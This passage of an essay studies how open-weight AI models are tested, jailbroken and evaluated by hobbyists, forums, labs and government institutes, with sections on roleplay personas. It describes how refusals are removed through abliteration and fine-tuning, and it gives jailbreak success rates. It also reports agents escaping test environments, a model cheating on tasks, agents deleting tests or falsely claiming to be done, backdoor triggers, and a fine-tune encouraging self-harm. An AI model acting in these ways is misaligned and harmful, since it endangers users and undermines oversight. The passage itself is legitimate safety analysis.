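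Developers can also pay for findings. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. Contests like this reward the dull work of reporting, because entrants have to document what they found. But this one lasted only a few weeks and covered one model. Someone who found a flaw in the same model a year later, or in one of the thousands of fine-tunes, would not have been paid for reporting it.

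Politics may discourage reports about Chinese models in particular. In July 2026, Nvidia head Jensen Huang published an open letter defending open weights, in response to news reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models. He argued, among other things, that a broad community of researchers and developers makes effective safeguards easier to achieve. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't.

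Huang was making the many-eyes argument, which depends on people reporting what they see. The threat of a ban gives hobbyists who rely on Qwen or Kimi a reason not to report problems. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, and Stokel-Walker reports that it has bought Hugging Face, which hosts the models. If Nvidia wants open models to look safe, it could invest in a good reporting system or prefer to keep the reports quiet, and it is too early to know which.

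### What developers hear on the forums

Hobbyists and developers talk to each other, mostly about what the next model should be able to do. In March 2025, a member of Google's Gemma team asked r/LocalLLaMA what people wanted from future versions. He wrote that the team had also asked before releasing Gemma 3, and had acted on the answers by adding longer context, a smaller model, image input and better support for many languages. Google was probably planning some of these improvements anyway, but his post is unusually direct evidence that a developer listened.

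All four improvements were new abilities, not safeguards. The change froggeric made to the Qwen template, which Alibaba may have adopted in August 2026, was not about safeguards either, and neither was users' complaint that Google had kept the name Gemma 4 for an updated model.

The members of r/LocalLLaMA who complained to each other about "paternalistic" filters wanted fewer safeguards, so a developer who followed the forum's wishes would produce a more capable model that refused less. That might be an improvement, since some refusals are foolish, but the developer wouldn't learn where the model was too willing to help.

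Some developers also hold question sessions on the forum, as Z.ai did in August 2025 and Moonshot did in November. For a few hours, any member can question the people who trained a model directly, which is much better access than most software companies offer. But popular questions get the most attention, and a careful description of a rare failure is unlikely to be popular. Nobody has to record the failure or say later whether the company fixed it. Developers could improve these sessions by posting a private address for reporting faults and returning after a month with a list of what they had done about them.

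### Proposals to make reporting easier

Researchers have proposed more formal systems, including two in papers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT. The 2024 paper proposed a "safe harbour", a promise by AI companies not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The 2025 paper proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company to receive the reports, and a shared centre to pass them to every developer whose models might have the same problem.

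Protection from suspension is useful to people who test ChatGPT, but local users have no account to lose. A promise not to sue would help a hobbyist who broke the Llama 4 rules during a test. However, it would bind only the company that made it and couldn't protect anyone from criminal law. It also wouldn't cover someone like Weidmann, whose dispute with Meta was about distributing altered models.

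A standard form would probably help hobbyists more. It could have fields for the exact file, the chat template, the level of compression and the number of attempts, which forum posts tend to leave out. A shared centre would be especially useful for open-weight models, because jailbreaks often work on several of them, and a finder can't be expected to know every company affected. The centre could also receive dangerous findings privately.

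None of this would persuade someone who thinks refusals are the problem, or change a copy its owner wants to keep. But many hobbyists would be willing to report a model that behaves badly toward its user. They need somewhere to send the report and some reason to think it will make a difference.

### A fine-tune that encourages self-harm

Suppose someone downloads a roleplay fine-tune from Hugging Face and mentions feeling hopeless during a long conversation, and the character encourages them to hurt themselves. If the person is in danger, they should contact a crisis line or emergency services before worrying about the model.

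Someone who wants to report the failure should first find out whether the fine-tuning caused it. They could repeat the conversation 20 times with the fine-tune and 20 times with the original model, using the right chat template for each and the same level of compression. If the real conversation is too private to share, an invented one may produce the same result. Suppose the fine-tune encourages self-harm in six runs and the original in none. If those six failures were spread at random across the 40 runs, all six would come from the fine-tune only about 1% of the time. The fine-tuning is therefore probably the cause, at least for this conversation.

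The user could then contact several people:

| Who to tell | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuner | Retrain the model on better data, add a warning or withdraw it | Change copies that people already have |
| Repackagers | Warn users or delete their compressed copies | Repair the behaviour by compressing the model again |
| The original developer | Look for the same weakness in its own model and train the next one to avoid it | Correct or recall somebody else's fine-tune |
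| Hugging Face | Label the model, restrict access or remove it | Reach copies on other sites or home computers |
| The maker of an app that offers the model | Switch to another model, or detect such conversations and show a crisis message | Help people who run the model in a different program |
| Other forum users | Repeat the test and warn people | Make anyone act |

The fine-tuner is the best person to contact first, because they know what went into the training data and can change it. However, they might be anonymous and no longer active. They might also reply that the character was meant to be cruel and that adults can choose what to read. That argument is stronger for a horror story than for a character that turns on a user who has mentioned feeling hopeless, so the report should make clear that the user had stopped role-playing.

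The original developer would have less to do. If its own model passed all 20 runs, the developer could reasonably say the fault wasn't in its weights. It might still want to know that a little roleplay training had undone this safeguard, since it could test its next model for the same weakness before release.

If the fine-tuner doesn't reply, the maker of an app that offers the model is probably the next best person to tell. The app's maker can't repair the weights but could replace the model in the app's menu, perhaps in an afternoon. That would protect the next user who starts the same kind of conversation.

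## Do hobbyists probe for catastrophic dangers?

Hobbyists rarely test for catastrophic dangers, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic on purpose. A user can gather decent evidence in one evening that a roleplay fine-tune encourages self-harm, but a few hours of conversation provide very little evidence about catastrophic risks. However, hobbyists have shown how easily users can remove a model's refusals, and anyone assessing an open-weight model has to take that into account.

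### What the assessments ask

An assessment starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what help from the AI model. The account needs to be specific enough to test, unlike "terrorists might use AI." It might describe a small group with some laboratory training whose experiments keep failing for reasons it can't work out. Evaluators can then measure whether the AI model can find the mistake in a failed procedure. OpenAI tested its altered version of gpt-oss this way.

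The assessors want to know a model's uplift, which is how much it improves someone's ability to do a harmful task over what they could already do with textbooks, search engines and older models. If 15% of a group could complete a task with the internet alone and 17% could complete it with a model as well, the uplift is two percentage points, even if the model's answers look alarming.

For biological and chemical weapons, the main question is whether a model gets people past the practical difficulties that stop most of them. For cyberattacks, it is whether a model can find flaws in important software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Defenders can use the same abilities, so an assessment also has to consider whether they or attackers gain more. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage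 over attackers using open models, according to Michigan Public.

Other questions are about the model's own conduct, such as whether it would deceive its users, secretly do bad work, or take actions that nobody asked for. These matter most when the model runs as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers all revealed cases in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

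### Why the tests are expensive

A good test of biological uplift resembles a medical trial. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. The control group gets the internet, and the other group gets the internet and the model. Experts then grade the results without knowing which volunteers had the model. Without the control group, nobody can tell whether the volunteers succeeded because of the model or would have succeeded anyway.

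Such a trial needs many people. If 15% of the control group would succeed and the model raised this to 25%, a worrying increase, the researchers would need roughly 250 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also can't ask anyone to make a real weapon, so they need specialists to design harmless tasks that are difficult in the same ways.

Cyberattacks are easier to score, because an exploit (a program or file that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or it doesn't. But an exploit usually takes several steps, and a model that manages only the first is much less dangerous than one that completes them all. What most concerned Anthropic's researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided not to release publicly, was its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one (Cheng,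 Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it counted the tasks in which the model reached each milestone along the way.

A model tested only on short tasks can seem more advanced than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On simulated network attacks that required many steps, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was seven months old.

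To test for deception or sabotage, researchers need to give the model long tasks with a chance to misbehave, repeat them many times, and have someone read what it did. They also need similar tasks in which misbehaving would gain it nothing, since a model that does bad work on both kinds is probably just incompetent. If the model can tell it is being tested, it may behave better than it otherwise would.

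CAISI finished its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. That is quick for a government agency, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights. Hobbyists are much faster, but they can only answer easier questions with tests that take a few hours.

### What forums test instead

The topics that Lee and colleagues published from r/LocalLLaMA give some idea of what members discuss. The largest named topics include open-source AI development (1,781 posts) and what people use local models for (1,054). Speech models, prompt engineering, translation, story writing and programming assistants each have a few hundred. None of the published topics is about weapons, cyberattacks or models that deceive their users.

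The published list of topics shows what some members discuss a lot, but it can't rule out that they discuss other subjects. Lee and colleagues published only the 23 of their 56 topics that suited their research questions, so a topic about dangerous behaviour could be among the other 33, which contain about 18,700 posts. One of the 23 is also a catch-all for posts that fitted nowhere else, and it holds 44% of the whole collection. It could include hundreds of careful posts about catastrophic risk that were never grouped into their own topic.

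Hobbyists mostly test and complain about how models handle politics, fiction, sexual content and programming, and about speed and compression. These are sensible things to test because they affect what hobbyists do with a model. Few people who use a model as a writing assistant need to know whether it could help someone cause an epidemic.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that 41% of the modified models on Hugging Face had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run easily on a laptop or a home graphics card. The models that worry assessors most are far bigger. GLM-5.3, for example, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, needs data-centre hardware. Hobbyists can rent that hardware, but most people won't do so just to satisfy their curiosity.

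This table compares the evidence that assessors need with what forums usually supply:

| Danger | Evidence needed | What forums mostly supply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Trials with a control group, harmless substitute tasks and expert graders | Counts of how often a model refuses |
| Major cyberattacks | Complete exploits and multi-stage attacks, run in isolation | Programming scores and jailbreaks |
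| Deception or sabotage | Long agent tasks with a chance to cheat, repeated many times | Complaints about wrong answers, loops and poor work |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Long tasks in a facility that the agent can't leave | Reports that a model uses its tools badly |
| Loss of safeguards | Tests of a model after a capable attacker has altered it | Altered models, often with a compliance rate |

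Hobbyists come closest to supplying what assessors need in the last row. Even there, a compliance rate gives only half of the answer.

### Willing but wrong

A compliance rate measures whether a model is willing to help, and says nothing about whether its help is any good. Suppose that someone sends 100 harmful requests to each of two models. (I have invented these numbers.)

| | Model A | Model B |
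|---|---|---|
| Requests it answers | 95 | 40 |
| Share of those answers that are right | 10% | 60% |
| Useful answers | 9.5 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 85.5 | 16 |

A refusal test would rank model A as far more dangerous because it answers more than twice as many requests, but model B gives about two and a half times as many useful answers. Model A might even hinder a would-be attacker who lacks the expertise to tell its 9.5 useful answers from its 85.5 bad ones.

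The gap grows if a project has several steps. Suppose an attacker needs five correct answers in a row, and each is right or wrong independently. Counting only the requests they answer, model A gets all five right about once in 100,000 tries and model B about 8% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and an attacker who can check each step can ask again when one fails. Checking is easy with a computer program, which either runs or crashes, but much harder with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks and can fail for many reasons.

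Now suppose somebody removes model B's safeguards, so that it answers 95 requests and is still right 60% of the time. It now gives 57 useful answers, while model A gains little because it hardly refused anything to begin with. So once the weights were public, the more capable model was the more dangerous one, despite its good safeguards. An attacker would be better off than with the original unless removing the safeguards cut model B's accuracy from 60% to about 25%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a model keeps its abilities when its safeguards are removed.

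### How much ability survives

In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared two ways of removing safeguards from six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: fine-tuning on data that included a small share of harmful examples, and abliteration. The study measured the models' refusals, general ability and factual reliability, and how readily they helped with cyberattacks.

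On seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, abliteration cost the models an average of 2.2% of their original scores. Fine-tuning cost them 13.4%. Neither loss is anywhere near what it would take to make model B useless to an attacker. But averages hide a good deal, as two of the six models show:

| Model | Refused harmful requests | Gave help with cyberattacks | Followed instructions correctly |
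|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 98.4% | 98.1% | 79.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 24.9% | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| After abliteration | 9.9% | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning version), original | 81.2% | 80.5% | 38.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 34.8% | 60.1% | 37.4% |
| After abliteration | 70.6% | 81.9% | 38.5% |

The Qwen results show that a refusal test can rank models in the wrong order. The fine-tuned version refused half as often as the abliterated one, so a hobbyist's leaderboard would have ranked it as more thoroughly uncensored. Yet it helped with a cyberattack less often than either the abliterated version or the original model. Fine-tuning also damaged the Llama model badly. It stopped following most instructions correctly, and when Halloran asked it to summarise conversations, 96.7% of its summaries contained factual errors, compared with 54.7% for the original.

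I don't put much weight on the cyberattack column as a measure of danger. The original Llama refused nearly every request in one test and was helpful 98.1% of the time in the other, which suggests the second set of requests was milder or the scoring more generous. The second test counted helpful responses, not successful attacks, so it still measures willingness more than competence. TamperBench showed that tampering doesn't have to do this much damage.

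Abliteration did more damage to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Two of the three lost more than 5% of their general ability, while every ordinary model lost less than 1%. Many of the newest open-weight models are reasoning models, so the 2.2% average may be too low for them. Exam scores could also miss other side effects, such as the changes in decision-making that Fafuła found.

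The best evidence about a large model comes from Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. Abliteration removed most of the model's refusals without lowering its score on science questions.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic's researchers tested how well GLM-5.3 could attack software and how easily somebody could get it to try, and published the results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Vonk, who usually argues in favour of running models at home, describes the tests in detail in a blog post, *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). The researchers ran them in isolated environments, against targets made only for the tests, and compared the results with those of Claude Mythos Preview.

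| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full control of a program, across 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could easily be chance, so the two models did about equally well on these tests. Even at success rates of 4% and 12%, an attacker can keep trying and needs only one exploit to work. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

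The researchers also had the models work on realistic problems. One researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that would have cost $20.40.

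To test the safeguards, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to carry out an attack in a simulated world, 50 times with each of three methods for getting around its refusals. It complied 64% of the time when they gave it a cover story, 92% when they interfered with its written reasoning, and every time after abliteration. The abliterated model might still refuse occasionally, since a model that refused 5% of the time would have about a one in 13 chance of complying with all 50 requests. It did refuse a few requests in the public tests, but somebody planning an attack would hardly notice refusals that rare.

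Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to abliterate GLM-5.3, and the researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. That is more than most hobbyists would spend on an experiment, yet modified versions were online within days of the release. According to Vonk, Z.ai waited two weeks after the launch to publish the weights while it finished its safety work, so the model did have safeguards. Fasano and colleagues wrote that it came "without meaningful safeguards". That seems fair because anyone can edit the weights, even though the model refused most harmful requests when people asked directly.

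CAISI's separate assessment, published on 17 September, is a useful check on Anthropic's results because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Vonk reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks but put it about four months behind the best American ones. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% in CAISI's assessment on the same browser test where Anthropic recorded a 12% success rate. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits.

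The best American model scored 100% by CAISI's method, so GLM-5.3 looks much weaker in that comparison than it does beside Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3, so a model that matched it would still be about four months behind. Experts can disagree about how to count as much as hobbyists do, but the experts here published their methods, so a reader can work out why 12% and 61% describe the same model.

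When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reports that the model cheated. These behaviours affect whether people can trust the model as an agent, even when nobody is using it for an attack.

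These tests don't measure how much harm the model has done. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). It does somewhat, since the most frightening predictions implied that attacks would follow quickly. But a month is a short time, criminals don't announce which model they used, and investigators may be unable to tell when the model ran on the attacker's own hardware.

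### What assessors can learn from hobbyists

Hobbyists' uncensored models and automated tool show that removing an open-weight model's safeguards can take very little skill, money and time. Assessors need this information for their threat models and would otherwise have to guess. Because the safeguards can be so easy to remove, assessors also need to test versions without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

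An assessment that relies on a model's refusals for the first few months after release is mistaken if hobbyists publish altered versions within days.

Users don't always need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits even in the official version. A security consultant told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Assessors can learn from such discussions which models criminals find convenient, but not how well the resulting attacks work.

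Hobbyists might also notice behaviour nobody thought to test for. Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation out of 10,000. A laboratory that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If 100,000 people each have ten conversations with the model, it will happen about 100 times. No company can afford to imitate the range of odd requests that so many people make.

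But the 100 incidents would happen to 100 different people. Each would see only one, perhaps on a heavily compressed copy of the model with the wrong chat template, and most would reasonably assume that something was wrong with their set-up. Someone would have to collect the incidents and recognise that they had something in common. This could happen at a private reporting centre, but it probably won't on a forum where each incident gets its own short-lived post.

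Some dangerous behaviour would also stay hidden from a crowd of this size. A backdoor, for example, is behaviour that somebody has trained a model to show only in response to a particular trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, a million ordinary conversations may never contain it. Hobbyists who inspect the weights might spot an unusual token, but a trigger made of ordinary words would leave no such clue.

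The best-documented hobbyist findings don't include a hidden backdoor in a developer's weights, a model that schemed against its users, or a dangerous ability that experts had missed. IQuest-Coder-V1 probably comes closest, because it looked up the human programmers' solutions, a kind of shortcut that assessors look for in agents. The model may have had no information indicating that this was wrong, but users caught it by reading what it had done instead of its score. Old threads that never got much attention may contain more serious discoveries.

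People who use local models as agents are best placed to discover misbehavior. They give the model real files, tools and hours of work, and they keep logs to find out why tasks fail. If an agent deletes a test to make its program pass, or says it has finished when it hasn't, the owner has a practical reason to report it and logs to support the report. I expect these users to produce more useful safety findings than people who count how often models refuse requests.

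### Why amateurs shouldn't check dangerous answers

Suppose a hobbyist gets an uncensored model to write what looks like a recipe for a chemical weapon. The answer is long, confidently worded and full of technical terms. The hobbyist can't tell whether it is correct, is missing a step, or is nonsense that would harm only the person who tried it. A chemist could judge some of it by reading, but checking it completely would require making the weapon.

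Asking another model doesn't solve this, because the second model may share the first one's mistakes, and a hobbyist can't tell when it does. Checking the answer against published sources means collecting dangerous information, so even an honest tester would end up with material that nobody should have, and might post part of it to support their claim.

A correct result would also be harmful to publish. A leaderboard that ranked uncensored models by the accuracy of their answers about weapons would be very useful to assessors, but attackers could also use it to choose which model to download. The UGI leaderboard does less damage partly because its questions cover easier subjects. For the most dangerous subjects, hobbyists would do better to measure only refusals, preferably with requests that a model should refuse but whose answers wouldn't help anyone much.

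Hacking is a partial exception, because a security enthusiast can set up a deliberately vulnerable machine, ask a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. This is legal in most places if the enthusiast owns the machine, and the result is far more informative than a compliance rate. But an agent capable enough to make the test interesting may also be able to escape a carelessly built test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had agents escape from their test environments, and a spare computer on a home network is unlikely to be more secure than theirs.

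A hobbyist who gets a dangerous-looking answer from a model can help without testing whether it is correct. They can record which model they used, the general subject and roughly how detailed the answer was, then send that privately to the developer or to a government institute that employs specialists. Most of these reports would describe nonsense that sounds confident, and a specialist could often establish that in a few minutes.

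## What do roleplay communities find out about model personas?

A persona is the character, voice and dispositions that a model keeps up in conversation. If the user doesn't assign one, the model uses its default, usually a polite and helpful assistant. Roleplayers spend a great deal of time watching models keep or lose the personas they assign, and they can check most of their findings themselves. Judging a recipe for a weapon takes a chemist, but anyone who has talked to a sarcastic pirate character for a week can tell when it starts to sound like a customer-service agent.

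### Character cards and long chats

Many roleplayers use SillyTavern, a free program that volunteers have developed since February 2023. It runs on the user's own machine and connects to a separate model, either local or hosted, so people who complain about the same character may be using different models.

To start a chat, the user picks or writes a character card, a text file that tells the model whom to play. A card for a lighthouse keeper might describe his history and his dislike of visitors, set the opening scene during a storm, and include a few lines of sample dialogue. The card also contains the character's first message, which sets the style for the rest of the chat.

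The program resends most of the card to the model before every reply, along with as much of the conversation as fits. According to SillyTavern's documentation page *Character Design*, a 1,000-token card fills about half the 2,048-token limit of an old model. That leaves room for about three exchanges. Many newer models accept more than 100,000 tokens, enough for a chat of several hundred turns if the computer has enough memory.

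When the context window fills up, the software drops the sample dialogue but keeps the description and scenario, unless the user changes a setting. This leaves the model with facts about the lighthouse keeper but no examples of how he talks. If a user reports that his voice has faded, the cause may be the missing examples rather than a weakness in the model, so a useful report needs to include how much text the model could read.

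Most tests of roleplay are too short to reveal such problems. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) note in *Persistent Personas?* that existing roleplay datasets average around five to ten turns. They tested conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

The length of a test matters because small risks at each turn add up. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* describes a test in which a model narrates one of 100 stories based on film synopses while a player tries to push the plot off course. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of only 42% after 20 turns. If the risk of failure were constant, it would be about 4% per turn. Four out of five runs would then pass a five-turn test, but only about 1% would survive for 100 turns.

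### What users complain about

Roleplayers report several kinds of failure again and again. I have invented these examples:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Drifting out of character | After 80 turns, the surly lighthouse keeper offers "three options to consider" |
| Forgetting | A soldier who lost an arm in the first battle claps his hands after the second |
| Stock phrases and repetition | The blacksmith, the queen and the thief all speak barely above a whisper |
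| Excessive agreeableness | A rival chess master calls the user's worst move brilliant |
| Speaking for the user | The user opens a door, and the reply describes the user bursting into tears and forgiving the murderer |
| Refusing in mid-scene | After an hour of siege warfare, the model won't describe one more wounded soldier |
| Villains who turn kind | A blackmailer burns the letters as soon as the victim looks sad |

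The most common complaint may be that characters forget, at least on hosted services. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by users of Character.AI, a popular site for chatting with invented characters. Users' most common expectation, found in 5,166 posts (23%), was that a character would follow the established context. Some users kept the character's memory up to date by hand.

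Users cause some of these failures themselves. *The JED+ format for character cards*, a community guide, tells card writers not to write anything for the user in the first message, probably because a model imitates earlier text in the conversation. If the opening describes what the user does, later replies will too, so when a model speaks for the user, the cause may be the card.

A model that forgets a character is missing an arm has clearly made a mistake, but a refusal or sudden kindness may be a safeguard working as the developer intended, though perhaps in the wrong place. Researchers have been more willing to study the first kind of complaint. For example, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes 300 character cards, 240 of which borrow themes from public communities, and tests models on ten of them. The researchers checked each card by hand for anything that took control of the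 user's character. They also screened out cards that mainly tested refusals, so their benchmark won't reveal much about refusals in the middle of a scene.

### How roleplayers compare models

Hobbyists usually choose a model by asking on a forum. Someone describes their graphics card and the stories they like, and others recommend fine-tunes. The best answers come from people who have used a model for weeks and can say, for instance, that it writes well until the chat gets long and then repeats itself. But each person has used different character cards, settings and levels of compression, and people who gave up on a model after ten minutes may not reply.

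Blind comparisons, in which the reader doesn't know which model wrote which text, prevent people from favouring a famous name, but they still depend on careful reading. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and runs its own writing leaderboard, argues that quick public votes reward impressive-looking prose. It has seen stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair, an error that a voter who spends a few seconds on each story won't notice.

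Several leaderboards replace human readers with a judge model. The best known is EQ-Bench, by the independent developer Samuel Paech. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, EQ-Bench's creative-writing test gives each model 32 prompts three times, scores the results against a set of criteria, and compares models in pairs. This is much more consistent than a forum thread. However, a judge model has biases and may mark down the dark or explicit writing that many roleplayers want. A test that asks for stories also can't show whether a model writes the user's character's part during a roleplay.

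Some leaderboards measure a single habit. NC Bench's *Sentence opener variety* checks how much models vary the beginnings of their sentences. Rocinante 12B, a community fine-tune, ranks sixth with 82.5%, well above the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 at 75.8%. Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scores 83.5% and ranks just below Rocinante, so a small model evidently doesn't need roleplay training to do well on this test.

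### Why characters fade

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the best test of the complaint that models slip out of character and back into the assistant persona. They had seven models, six of them open-weight, play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about their life and tastes, and in the other half asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points and gave the model the same test questions every time.

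The characters lost their knowledge, style and consistency as the conversations went on, and they faded faster when the user asked for help with tasks. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those the same model gave without a character. By the end, the researchers' software found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the default assistant's. None of the conversations came close to filling the models' context windows, so the change can't be explained by earlier text being cut off. Characters also faded in larger models, though less.

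The results on refusals also confirm what roleplayers had been saying. In the interviews, the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests as the conversation went on. For example, the researchers asked a model playing Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series, how to stage a massacre for a TV show. It answered in character at the start but refused after 102 rounds. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, so the same change made them safer but worse at acting.

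A model scored the answers, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with one researcher's. The bigger difference from real roleplay is that the questions came from a fixed list. A real user would notice the lighthouse keeper offering three options, delete the reply and try again, which probably helps some characters last longer.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found models drifting in the opposite direction. They recorded the internal states of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, while each played 275 roles. For each model, they subtracted the average state across all the roles from the average state of the default persona, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Consultants and reviewers lie towards one end, and ghosts and bards towards the other.

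Their work builds on 2025 research by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi (whose earlier work led to abliteration) and others, who found similar directions for individual character traits and called them persona vectors. According to Lu and colleagues, that research also showed that training can shift a model's character along these directions in unexpected ways.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

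The two results are more compatible than they seem. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. Whatever character the model is playing, a request for a recipe moves it towards the assistant, and a confession of despair moves it away. That would explain why characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, but it doesn't fully explain why they also faded in the interviews. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the description of the character has less influence as the conversation grows.

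### A safeguard that could spoil a story

Playing a character can weaken a model's safeguards. Lu and colleagues tried jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to go along with harmful requests, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%. Distance from the assistant persona made harmful answers more likely, but the character mattered too. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet demons gave more harmful answers.

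The researchers' remedy, activation capping, stops the model's internal state from moving too far from the assistant. If h is the state, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the limit, the new state is:

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state lies towards the assistant end. If v has length 1 and the limit is 5, a state that measures 7 stays as it is, while one that measures 3 moves up to 5. Applying this to several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without making two of the models noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence.

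Those tests didn't include playing a character, and capping would probably make a model worse at it, since the model has to move away from the assistant persona to play a convincing demon. Roleplayers and safety researchers can disagree about whether the same event is a failure. For example, if a user stops playing and says they feel hopeless, a model playing a cruel character should turn back into a helpful assistant, even though this ruins the scene.

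### Can a safe model play a villain?

In *Too Good to be Bad*, researchers from the Chinese company Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University tested the complaint about kind villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked 18 models and model settings to play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model looked for anything out of character and gave each mistake a severity from 1 to 5. These are the average scores:

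| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The scores fell most between the good characters and the egoists, and changed little between the egoists and the outright malicious characters. Models therefore seem to have more trouble portraying self-interest than evil.

Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced villains' cunning with crude aggression, which partly corrects the users' complaint that models make villains too nice. In one scene, the queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult and threaten each other, which was villainous but didn't suit two characters who live by manipulation.

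The researchers blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. The Claude models, known for strong safety training, played villains poorly for their general ability, and the three models that played them best, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, are all open-weight. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in many other ways. The results for individual traits also fit less well than the averages. Models lost slightly more points when they played loyal heroes than when they played cruel villains, even though safety training doesn't discourage loyalty.

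Yi and colleagues tested single scenes, so they couldn't see whether a villain softens over 200 turns. A test of that would also have to allow for characters who have good reason to change. Users complain when a blackmailer repents because the victim looked sad, but the same change after a long and painful story may be good writing. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) argues that most benchmarks compare a character with a fixed profile, and it introduces a test based partly on *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and the Harry Potter books, where relationships develop over years.

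### From stock phrases to a training method

Roleplayers' complaints about repetition have led to new sampling methods, which are rules for choosing each next token based on the probabilities the model assigns. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who also created Heretic, published two in 2024. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") makes the model less likely to repeat a sequence of words already in the chat. XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") sometimes removes the most likely tokens so that the model has to pick a less likely one. SillyTavern offers both as settings.

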